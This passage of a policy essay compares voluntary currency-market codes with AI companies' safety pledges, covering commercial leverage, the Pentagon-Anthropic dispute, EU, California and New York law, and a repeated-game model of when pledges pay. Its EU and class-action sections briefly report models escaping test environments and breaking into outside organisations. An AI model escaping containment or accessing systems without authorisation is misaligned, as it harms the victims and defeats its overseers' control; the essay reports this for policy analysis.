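Trading partners can also report bad conduct. Chris Knight of XTX Markets, a firm that trades entirely by computer, said its staff had noticed a new kind of "spoof", an attempt to mislead the market with fake orders. It involved only about $20 million of volume, but they worried that somebody was testing the method and would use it on a large scale if nobody objected. Knight said the firm saw reporting such things to the trading platform as a duty. XTX could spot the spoof because it traded in the same market and had the data, and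 it had an interest in stopping it.

The GFXC would still rather have clients sign. It argues in its Frequently Asked Questions that a buy-side signature shows dealers what the client expects and so strengthens market discipline. The argument has some merit, since a client that has signed can't easily be accused of asking for standards it won't accept itself. But a large client that asks precise questions and is prepared to take its business elsewhere probably has more influence than a small one that has signed.

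### Who could put pressure on an AI company?

An AI company has no counterparties in the currency market's sense, but it does depend on other organisations. Several could withhold something it wants:

| Group | What it could withhold | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Large business customers | Fees for using the models | The released model, published reports, security certificates |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power | How much computing power the company buys, but little of what it does with it |
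| Insurers | Cover against lawsuits and losses | Past claims and whatever the company tells them |
| Investors | Money and, sometimes, votes | Accounts and legally required disclosures; large investors may learn more |
| Governments as buyers | Contracts | Whatever the contract entitles them to, plus any test results they have |

Business customers ask for safeguards when they might be harmed themselves. In April 2025 JPMorgan Chase's head of information security published an open letter to the bank's suppliers, telling software companies to give security at least as much priority as launching new products. A bank that sends its data to an outside service has reason to care about that service's security, and it can ask for audits and certificates before signing a contract.

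The same bank has much less reason to ask whether an AI company will pause before building a dangerous model, because most of the harm would fall on others. Leaving would also achieve little, because AI customers are in the position Debelle said currency clients used to be in. A customer that left Anthropic because it dropped its promise to pause would probably go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose frameworks also let them take competitors' safeguards into account.

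Customers could still ask for a narrower contract term, such as a yearly statement of adherence. If the statement was false, the customer would have a legal claim, which is more than a currency client gets from a Statement of Commitment.

Suppliers of computing power have far more leverage, because no frontier company can train a model without them. Microsoft used this kind of leverage in September 2025, when it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content, in line with its privacy commitments, and thanked the Guardian for reporting information it could not have obtained itself.

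A cloud company would have the same trouble with an AI developer. It might notice a very large training run, but it wouldn't normally know whether the developer had finished the safety tests its framework required. The cloud company also has strong reasons not to ask. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, while Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion in Anthropic. Suppliers that cut off such a customer would lose its business and damage their own investment, whereas the Reserve Bank of Australia risked almost nothing by threatening its dealers.

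### Insurers and investors

Insurers have long made customers safer, for example by charging less to cover buildings with sprinklers. They could do the same for AI by offering cheaper cover to companies that keep to a safety framework. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Its customers are mostly worried about ordinary business losses, such as those caused by an agent leaking data or giving a client wrong information.

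Some larger insurers have moved the other way. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims related to AI. Exclusions may make companies that use AI more careful, since they would have to pay for their own mistakes. But an insurer that covers none of the risk has no reason to inspect safeguards.

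The severe risks in the safety frameworks are especially hard to insure. Insurers have no record of past losses to set prices from, and a catastrophe could cost more than the insurer and the AI company are worth together. A company that can't be made to pay for most of the harm will also buy less insurance than the danger justifies. Insurance therefore seems better suited to covering everyday failures than to enforcing the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

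Investors have plenty of leverage over companies that need tens of billions of dollars, but they have often used it to get better returns. In spring 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investor, led a deal to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had chosen to cap its investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. The investors got OpenAI to remove that cap in the restructuring it completed that October, though the non-profit kept control of the company.

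Investors had another chance to object when Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, but they bought heavily despite the critics' public statement and the company's own disclosure about automated research. The sale shows that a company can announce a serious warning sign and still raise money easily. It doesn't prove that investors don't care about safety, since some buyers may have thought Anthropic safer than its rivals.

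At older companies, shareholders who want more caution may not have the votes. Alphabet's founders and Meta's chief executive hold special shares that give them most of the votes at their companies. Selling shares to the public does help in one way, because a company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits and penalties. Its lawyers will therefore want the safety claims in its filings to be accurate, but the legal risk may also encourage vaguer claims.

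### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can write rules for a model's behaviour into a contract. In July 2025 the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. This order was about political bias, but an agency could use the same kind of clause to hold a supplier to its own safety framework.

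The US Department of Defense used its position as a buyer to demand fewer limits. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

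Amodei set out the company's case in a public statement in February 2026. He supported most military uses of AI but argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that AI could combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale that lawmakers had not anticipated.

The Pentagon answered that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in illegal surveillance, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. This concern is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander wouldn't want to find out during an operation that a company objected to the mission. But companies are normally free to decide what they sell, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

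Besides taking its business elsewhere, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label is for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and it can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' work for the military. The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

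On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The courts were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, so neither ruling settles whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

The two limits were not part of the White House or Seoul commitments, so the dispute doesn't test those pledges directly. It is still some of the better evidence that an AI company will keep to a limit even when doing so harms the company, since Anthropic could have avoided the designation by dropping the limits. It also shows how easily a buyer can find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks breaking down. It said its contract allowed lawful uses but kept similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

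A currency dealer that refused the Reserve Bank of Australia's terms would have lost business to dealers that had promised to behave better. Anthropic, by contrast, was punished for insisting on a limit. Any company considering a similar limit must now allow for the risk that its largest customer will treat the company as a threat.

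## What does a regulator's endorsement add to a voluntary code?

In Britain, a regulator's endorsement gives people who follow a voluntary code some protection if the regulator later questions their conduct. It doesn't make the code compulsory, and there seems to be no public case in which the regulator punished someone mainly for departing from an endorsed code. Lawmakers have gone further with AI. The European Union has tied a voluntary code to legal duties backed by large fines, and California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework.

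### How Britain recognises a code

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched its recognition scheme in July 2018. The British review of the rigging scandals had recommended that it use its rules on individual conduct to give industry codes "teeth". FCA's *Recognised industry codes* sets out the process:

1. The body that wrote the code applies for recognition and explains how the code meets the criteria.
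2. The FCA assesses the code and may ask for more information or a meeting.
3. If it sees a preliminary case for recognition, it asks the public for views.
4. If it still thinks recognition would be beneficial, it lists the code on its website for three years.
5. The authors can revise the code and apply for another three years. If they don't, recognition ends.

Under the policy statement that created the FCA's recognition scheme (FCA, 2018), a code must cover conduct that binding rules don't already deal with. It must be free to use, and people other than its authors must have had a chance to criticise it. It can't condone anything the FCA has objected to. Ideally, it is also clear, practical and widely supported. The FCA can withdraw recognition at any time if the code stops meeting the criteria.

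The FCA doesn't write the codes or press anyone to submit one, and it planned to recognise only a few. In 2019 it recognised the first two, the FX Global Code and the UK Money Markets Code, after everyone who responded to its consultation had agreed that they met the criteria (FCA). It added the Global Precious Metals Code in 2021. The current recognition of all three runs from 4 November 2025 to 3 November 2028.

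The FCA limits recognition to three years because the old codes were rarely updated. But recognition covers only the version of a code that existed on a particular date, so it can lag behind later updates. The FCA did not recognise the December 2024 version of the FX Global Code until November 2025, although the delay probably did little harm because the changes were minor.

### Why a trader might care

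Spot currency trading is largely unregulated in Britain, so a bank doesn't need the FCA's permission for that business alone. But it usually needs permission for its other business, and this brings most of its staff under the FCA's rules on individual conduct. Rule 5 requires them to "observe proper standards of market conduct" in everything they do in their jobs, regulated or not.

Rule 5 doesn't define proper standards, but the FCA says that following a recognised code will generally indicate that a person is meeting the rule in unregulated business. Under its penalties policy, the FCA will usually not take action over behaviour that it considers to be in line with the code.

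Suppose a client complains that a London trader rejected its request unfairly. The trader has a good answer if they promptly made only the checks that Principle 17 of the FX Global Code allows. If they waited to see where the price went, they would need another argument that this was proper. The code doesn't settle either case, but it gives both sides something more specific to discuss than "proper standards".

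Some firms wanted the FCA to go further and confirm that anyone following a recognised code was meeting Rule 5. The FCA refused because codes are often high-level and don't use legal language. It expects people to follow the spirit of a code as well as the letter.

The bank must also train staff in the conduct rules, monitor them and discipline them where necessary. Named senior managers must take reasonable steps to see that this happens. A manager who signs off a dealing policy therefore has a personal reason to read the code, whereas a Statement of Commitment is a promise from the firm.

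This personal risk seems to have affected some dealers. After the FCA's 2021 warning about additional hold times, the consultant David Woolcock said in FX Markets' *FCA move brings regulatory risk to use of hold times* that bank clients were "rapidly scrambling" to update their disclosures. The head of currency trading at a large European asset manager said that anyone who could sign off such a delay should now be very careful. These comments are evidence of concern and of work on disclosures, but they don't show how long dealers actually held requests.

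Woolcock also suggested that people could go to jail, which looks exaggerated. Breaking a conduct rule isn't a crime in itself, although the FCA can fine a person or ban them from the industry.

### What the FCA won't do

The FCA doesn't supervise firms or individuals against recognised codes in unregulated markets. It won't take action solely because someone has breached one. Firms don't have to explain departures from a code and can meet proper standards in some other way. For misconduct in unregulated business, the FCA said it would concentrate on cases of serious harm to consumers or markets.

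Rule 5 also leaves a gap, because it binds individuals while the equivalent principle for firms mostly covers only regulated business. The FCA acknowledged that this might be an anomaly, since the problem may lie in a firm's business model rather than in the actions of a few staff. It asked whether to extend the firms' principle to unregulated business, but shelved the idea after many respondents objected that this would bring in regulation "by the backdoor" without Parliament's approval.

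Recognition also gives firms little reason to sign. According to the FCA, signatories are no more likely than anyone else to face action for departing from a code, and a recognised code is relevant to everyone who does the business it covers. An authorised hedge fund that follows the FX Global Code can get the same protection whether or not it signs. When the FCA renewed recognition in 2025, six years after recognition began, Andrea Rosen of the Bank of England was still calling for more hedge funds to take part.

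### Has the FCA punished anyone?

No public enforcement case seems to have depended on a recognised code. The FCA has fined individuals under its conduct rules, but prominent recent cases concern dishonesty. In August 2026, for example, it fined a person in wholesale broking £121,200 for acting without integrity, which falls under Rule 1. The FCA's list for 2025 includes other integrity cases, some of which also involved a lack of openness with regulators.

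A regulator that can prove dishonesty has little need to argue about a voluntary code, which may be why the codes don't appear. They could still have influenced private warnings, or investigations that the FCA dropped. The Full FX argued that recognition at least tells everyone the grounds on which the FCA would judge a case, and that it might carry some weight in court. This is plausible but still mostly untested after seven years.

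### The recognised code that banks abandoned

The FCA once recognised a fourth set of standards, which covered lending to small businesses. They came from the Lending Standards Board, which checked whether its registered lenders kept their promises. The FCA recognised the standards in 2023, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, and removed them from its list after the board closed on 31 October 2025.

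In its own account, *Mind the Gap* (2025), the Lending Standards Board blames the largest high-street banks, which left its business standards in 2024 and 2025. The banks argued that the FCA's new Consumer Duty, a binding rule on how firms treat retail customers, gave enough protection. The board replied that the duty was never meant to cover lending to small businesses, much of which the FCA doesn't regulate. Once the biggest banks had left, smaller lenders found it harder to justify staying, and the board could no longer cover its costs.

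The Lending Standards Board's last review found 102 areas of non-compliance, an average of 6.4 per registered firm, which implies about 16 firms. Lenders had dealt with more than two-thirds of them by June 2025, according to Credit Connect's *Lending Standards Board announces closure* (2025). The FX Global Code has no comparable inspections, so a bank that stays signed up runs much less risk of embarrassment.

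A body isn't neutral when it explains its own closure, and the banks were also under pressure to cut costs. But the FCA's recognition clearly didn't stop them from leaving. It protected people who followed the standards without disadvantaging those who left, and a new law in a related area gave the banks a respectable reason to go.

### Hong Kong and Australia

Hong Kong's banking regulator is more direct than the FCA, because it expects banks to renew their Statements as well as follow the code.

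Australia's securities regulator uses the FX Global Code much as the FCA does, according to The Full FX. Australian law also has a stronger option for codes that protect consumers. Since 2021, the regulator has been able to designate particular promises in a code it approves as "enforceable code provisions", and a firm that breaks one can face a civil penalty. A code can therefore contain a few legally enforceable promises alongside others that remain aspirations, which might suit AI companies' frameworks too.

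### What signing the EU's AI code gives a company

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice resembles British recognition in that the law imposes a broad duty and a voluntary code offers one accepted way of meeting it. But the EU's duty falls on the company itself, and an official body can enforce it directly.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. One chapter covers transparency, another covers copyright, and a third covers safety and security at the companies with the most advanced models.

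The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a signatory can show it complies with the AI Act by adhering to the code. It should then have less paperwork and more legal certainty than a company that proves compliance another way. When the first list of signatories came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under such codes into account when it sets a fine.

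The safety chapter overlaps with much of the Seoul commitments. Each signatory writes a framework, defines what level of risk it considers acceptable, and gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The signatory also promises to go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise to hold back a model that the company can't make safe enough, but a public authority can now ask to see the company's reasoning.

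### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that the European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's current list has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Eight names from an earlier version of the list are no longer on it, among them Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology. None of the eight is a well-known developer of AI models, so their departures are probably weak evidence of what the large companies think of the code.

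xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, calling the code too restrictive, and the first list contained no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed. A company that declines gives up the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted, but the Act applies to it all the same.

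Of the 16 companies that first made the Seoul commitments, eight have signed the EU code in full and xAI has signed part of it. Meta, Inflection, Naver, Samsung, G42, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute have not signed. Some of these seven may have little general-purpose AI business in Europe, so it would be wrong to count them all as refusals. Meta is the clearest example of a company that made the Seoul commitments but rejected a code with legal consequences.

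### The first test of the EU's powers

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. It can even require a company to withdraw a model from the market. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in evidence that customers would never see.

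Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information. The staff available to use these powers looked small, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models as enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

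The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, described the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. The Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have signed the code or be complying with its three chapters in another way. The code therefore seems to be the Office's benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

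Two incidents in the summer provided a harder test. OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

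Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office's wider questions to developers covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, how outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor their use.

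By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that these could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research activities. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same issue. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the Act does not cover testing incidents, it will miss some of the risks that the safety frameworks were meant to address, since a company can lose control of a model long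 before selling it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code in full. This didn't protect them from questions, although it might still reduce a fine. The possible investigations also go much further than anything the FCA is known to have done with a recognised currency code.

### How California can punish a broken promise

By contrast, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes the company's own framework part of what the law enforces.

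The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and uses outside assessors. It must also follow the framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

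A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

A company might promise to test its most advanced model every three months but finish three days late, as Anthropic once did under its own policy. Before SB 53, this was an embarrassment. Now it could be a small violation if the promise is in the framework the law covers. A company that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would probably have done nothing wrong.

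An early dispute showed how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards for such models in case they acted against their developers' intentions. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so the Midas Project couldn't take its reading of the framework to court itself.

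### New York's version and the federal challenge

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks. The agreed start date was 1 January 2027.

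| Scheme | Role of the voluntary text | What the law can punish | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code recognition | Evidence of proper conduct | A person's failure to observe proper standards | No fixed limit |
| EU code of practice | One way to show compliance | A company's breach of the AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The company's framework becomes binding while it is in force | Breaking the framework, among other things | $1 million per violation |
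| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic raised about 80,000 times the amount of a $1 million fine in its November 2026 share sale. The EU's maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A formal finding that a company had broken its own safety promise might hurt it more than California's fine, especially with investors and the press.

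The federal government has also tried to limit state laws of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and called for a national law that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them. But a company deciding how much to promise has to allow for the chance that the legal penalty will disappear.

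### Where the Manchester Compact fits

Britain, which gave the currency code its clearest regulatory backing, has no similar arrangement for AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

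The compact is still a proposal for governments. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

This order makes it harder to copy the FCA's scheme. Recognition works because a trader already has a legal duty to observe proper standards, and the code helps to show what those are. Frontier developers in Britain have no equivalent duty. If the government endorsed a safety code, following it wouldn't satisfy any particular legal obligation, and ignoring it wouldn't be evidence of a breach. The compact could help countries agree on a standard, much as the central bank governors did when they commissioned the currency code, but national laws would still have to give companies a reason to meet it.

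### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Firms raised a similar worry when the FCA designed its scheme for recognising codes. Some of the 39 respondents feared that recognition would give codes a "quasi-legal status" and affect how people wrote future ones. Firms might avoid the codes if they thought recognition would hold them to higher standards, and code writers might not submit them for recognition.

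Those fears have not come true for the currency code. The FCA recognised it in 2019, and two years later the GFXC strengthened it and issued stricter guidance on last look. The number of signatories kept growing. This is only modest evidence, because the FCA had stressed that it wouldn't enforce the code directly, and a weak legal threat shouldn't deter many firms.

The Lending Standards Board's experience supports the worry in a different form. Its voluntary code on bank transfer fraud covered prevention and detection as well as refunds for victims. By the board's account, the compulsory scheme that replaced it in late 2024 covered only refunds. The board had an interest in making its own code look better, but the narrowing makes sense, since a regulator can check a refund much more easily than whether a bank tried hard enough to prevent a fraud.

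For AI, the most suggestive evidence comes from Anthropic. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. Keeping the two apart limits what the state can punish. Two months later the company revised the voluntary policy and dropped its general promise to pause. That promise wasn't in the document written for the law, and the company gave other reasons that had little to do with California, so the timing alone doesn't show that fear of the law prompted the change.

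The twelve companies in the 2025 study also wrote vague promises in their frameworks before SB 53 was in force, when nobody could fine them. Legal penalties may encourage vagueness, but they can't explain it in these frameworks.

The design of the law probably matters more than whether it has penalties. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to commit to as little as possible. New York's original ban on risky releases would have set a minimum, but it was dropped during negotiations. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk applies however little a company promises, which removes much of the benefit of promising less.

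The EU code also contains the best counterexample to the objection. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have promised in the code to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and Anthropic remained a signatory after dropping the general promise to pause from its own policy. Each company still defines "acceptable" for itself. The AI Office can challenge a definition that is too lax, but has not yet done so publicly.

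## Which conditions behind the market codes are missing in frontier AI?

The market codes had help from the kind of market they govern. Seven conditions made it easier to get firms to sign and to behave accordingly:

- Firms deal with each other every day.
- Most dealers judge other firms' conduct and have their own judged in turn.
- A breach usually harms a client that somebody can identify.
- Keeping the code costs little.
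- Courts and regulators had already punished the worst conduct.
- Public bodies trade in the market themselves.
- Firms largely agree on what good practice is.

Frontier AI fully meets none of the seven conditions, although it partly meets several. But at least four of them already held while traders were rigging the benchmarks. Dealers traded with each other daily, both buying and selling, central banks were among their customers, and the clients who lost money could be identified. The punishment and the single written standard came later, so they probably explain more of the codes' success than the other conditions do.

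### Trading every day, on both sides

A bank that treats another bank badly may want a price from it the next day. The other bank can then quote a slightly worse price until the first one behaves. The threat is believable because carrying it out costs the other bank very little.

Banks also switch roles. A bank that rejects its clients' requests during last look can have its own requests rejected when it trades on another bank's prices, so it has some reason to want a fair rule. Clients such as pension funds don't switch roles, because they never hold anyone else's requests.

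AI companies mostly compete for the same customers. When they buy from each other, the contracts are few and very large, like Anthropic's agreement to buy computing power from Microsoft. A supplier can't use a contract like that to show mild displeasure, as a bank can by quoting a worse price. Developers are also poorly placed to judge each other. OpenAI, for example, has no routine way to find out whether Google finished its safety tests.

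An industry body could do some of the judging for them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. But federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. Without that legal backing, an AI body would have much less power over its members.

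### Who gets hurt, and who can complain?

A client that loses money to unfair last look can investigate and complain, but the dangers that AI safety frameworks address would mostly harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

The incidents of summer 2026 are a partial exception, because the organisations that the models broke into were identifiable victims. OpenAI now faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a Wired report that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed it in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs also argue that it is no defence that the models acted on their own.

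That case could begin only because something had already gone wrong outside the company. If a developer skips a promised safety test and by luck no one is harmed, it has still broken its pledge, but there is no injured party to sue.

### What does keeping the promise cost?

After a dealer adopts the FX Global Code, its main cost is the profit it gives up on practices such as last look. Central bankers still worried about asking for too much, and in its 2020 assessment the BIS Markets Committee advised the GFXC to consider the burden on the market before adding to the Code.

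AI pledges vary far more in how much a company gives up to keep them. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, but a company that holds back a finished model for a year could lose its place among the leaders.

Much depends on whether competitors hold back too. Amodei has argued that a speed limit on AI that improves itself would mean giving up "relatively little strategic advantage" if the United States and its adversaries both accepted it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company that adopted the same limit alone would have no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

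### Do firms agree on good practice?

Drafting the FX Global Code raised few serious disagreements. Nobody needed new research to establish that sharing clients' orders with rival banks was wrong. The Code has made less progress on pre-hedging, where firms disagree about what is acceptable.

AI developers agree on many safety practices, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, but not on how much risk is too much or which test results would prove that a model is safe enough. California's SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed.

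This condition could improve with time. Regulators that can compare several companies' methods and results may learn which methods work, which would make a common standard easier to write. In 2015 the central banks could start from regional codes that already covered much of the subject.

### Public bodies as customers and participants

Central banks sign the same Statement of Commitment as the dealers they trade with, so they can set an example as well as threaten to trade with other dealers.

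Governments also buy AI, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government customer may want fewer limits. The British and American governments don't build frontier models, so they can't follow the pledges they ask for the way a central bank can follow the Code.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball.

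### When does keeping a promise pay?

A simple model makes it clearer how these conditions work together. In what economists call a repeated game, the same firms face the same choice again and again, and what a firm does now affects how others treat it later. Suppose a company has made a pledge:

- k is its profit in each period while it keeps the pledge.
- d is its profit in each period while it breaks the pledge unnoticed.
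- n is its profit in each period after others catch it.
- T is the number of periods before they catch it.
- δ (the Greek letter delta) is the weight it puts on the next period. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents to it now.

A developer benefits most from breaking the pledge unnoticed (d), less from keeping it (k), and least from getting caught breaking it (n), so d > k > n. Once the punishment starts, it lasts forever.

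A company that always keeps the pledge earns k now, then δk, then δ²k, and so on, measured in today's money. The whole series adds up to:

k / (1 − δ)

A company that breaks the pledge earns d for T periods and n in every period after that. The first part adds up to d(1 − δᵀ) / (1 − δ), and the second to nδᵀ / (1 − δ). Keeping the pledge therefore pays at least as well if:

k / (1 − δ) ≥ [d(1 − δᵀ) + nδᵀ] / (1 − δ)

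Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives k ≥ d − δᵀ(d − n). Rearranging this gives the condition:

**δᵀ ≥ (d − k) / (d − n)**

The numerator is what the company gains in each period by breaking the pledge, and the denominator is how far its profit falls when others catch it. The numerator stays small when the pledge costs the company little to keep. Trading partners, public customers and prosecutors can increase the denominator by lowering n. Clients who can examine their own trades shorten T, and a clear standard helps everyone recognise a breach.

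The table compares two invented cases, a currency dealer and an AI company. Each of the two middle rows changes one thing about the dealer.

| Case | k | d | n | T | Lowest δ at which keeping the pledge pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency dealer | 10 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Dealer with slower detection | 10 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Dealer with more to gain | 10 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| AI company | 10 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 0.96 |

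For the dealer, the fraction is (11 − 10) / (11 − 6), or 0.20, so even a very short-sighted dealer would keep this promise. For the AI company, it is (30 − 10) / (30 − 6), or about 0.83. Because detection takes four periods, δ⁴ must be at least 0.83, so δ must be about 0.96 or higher.

If each period lasts three months, the AI company does better by keeping its pledge only if it values a dollar of profit a year from now at 83 cents or more. An investor who wants a return of 25% a year values that dollar at 80 cents, so that investor would do better if the company broke its pledge.

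δ also has to allow for the chance that there won't be a next period. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance each quarter that one developer will win the race outright, after which nobody's reputation will matter. Its δ can't then be higher than 0.9, however patient its owners are. A belief that the race will soon be over is therefore bad for pledges, whether or not it is true.

The first row uses a favorable case for the currency market. A large fund might catch unfair last look within a quarter, but almost seven years passed between the start of the "Cartel" collusion and the first big settlements. With the dealer's profits and a T of 28 quarters, δ would have to be at least 0.94, nearly as high as for the AI company, so slow detection can cancel most of the advantage of a promise that costs little to keep.

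Detection can be slow in AI too, with the public learning of a problem long after some employees do. Duball cites a late-September New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

### What earlier prosecutions did for the currency code

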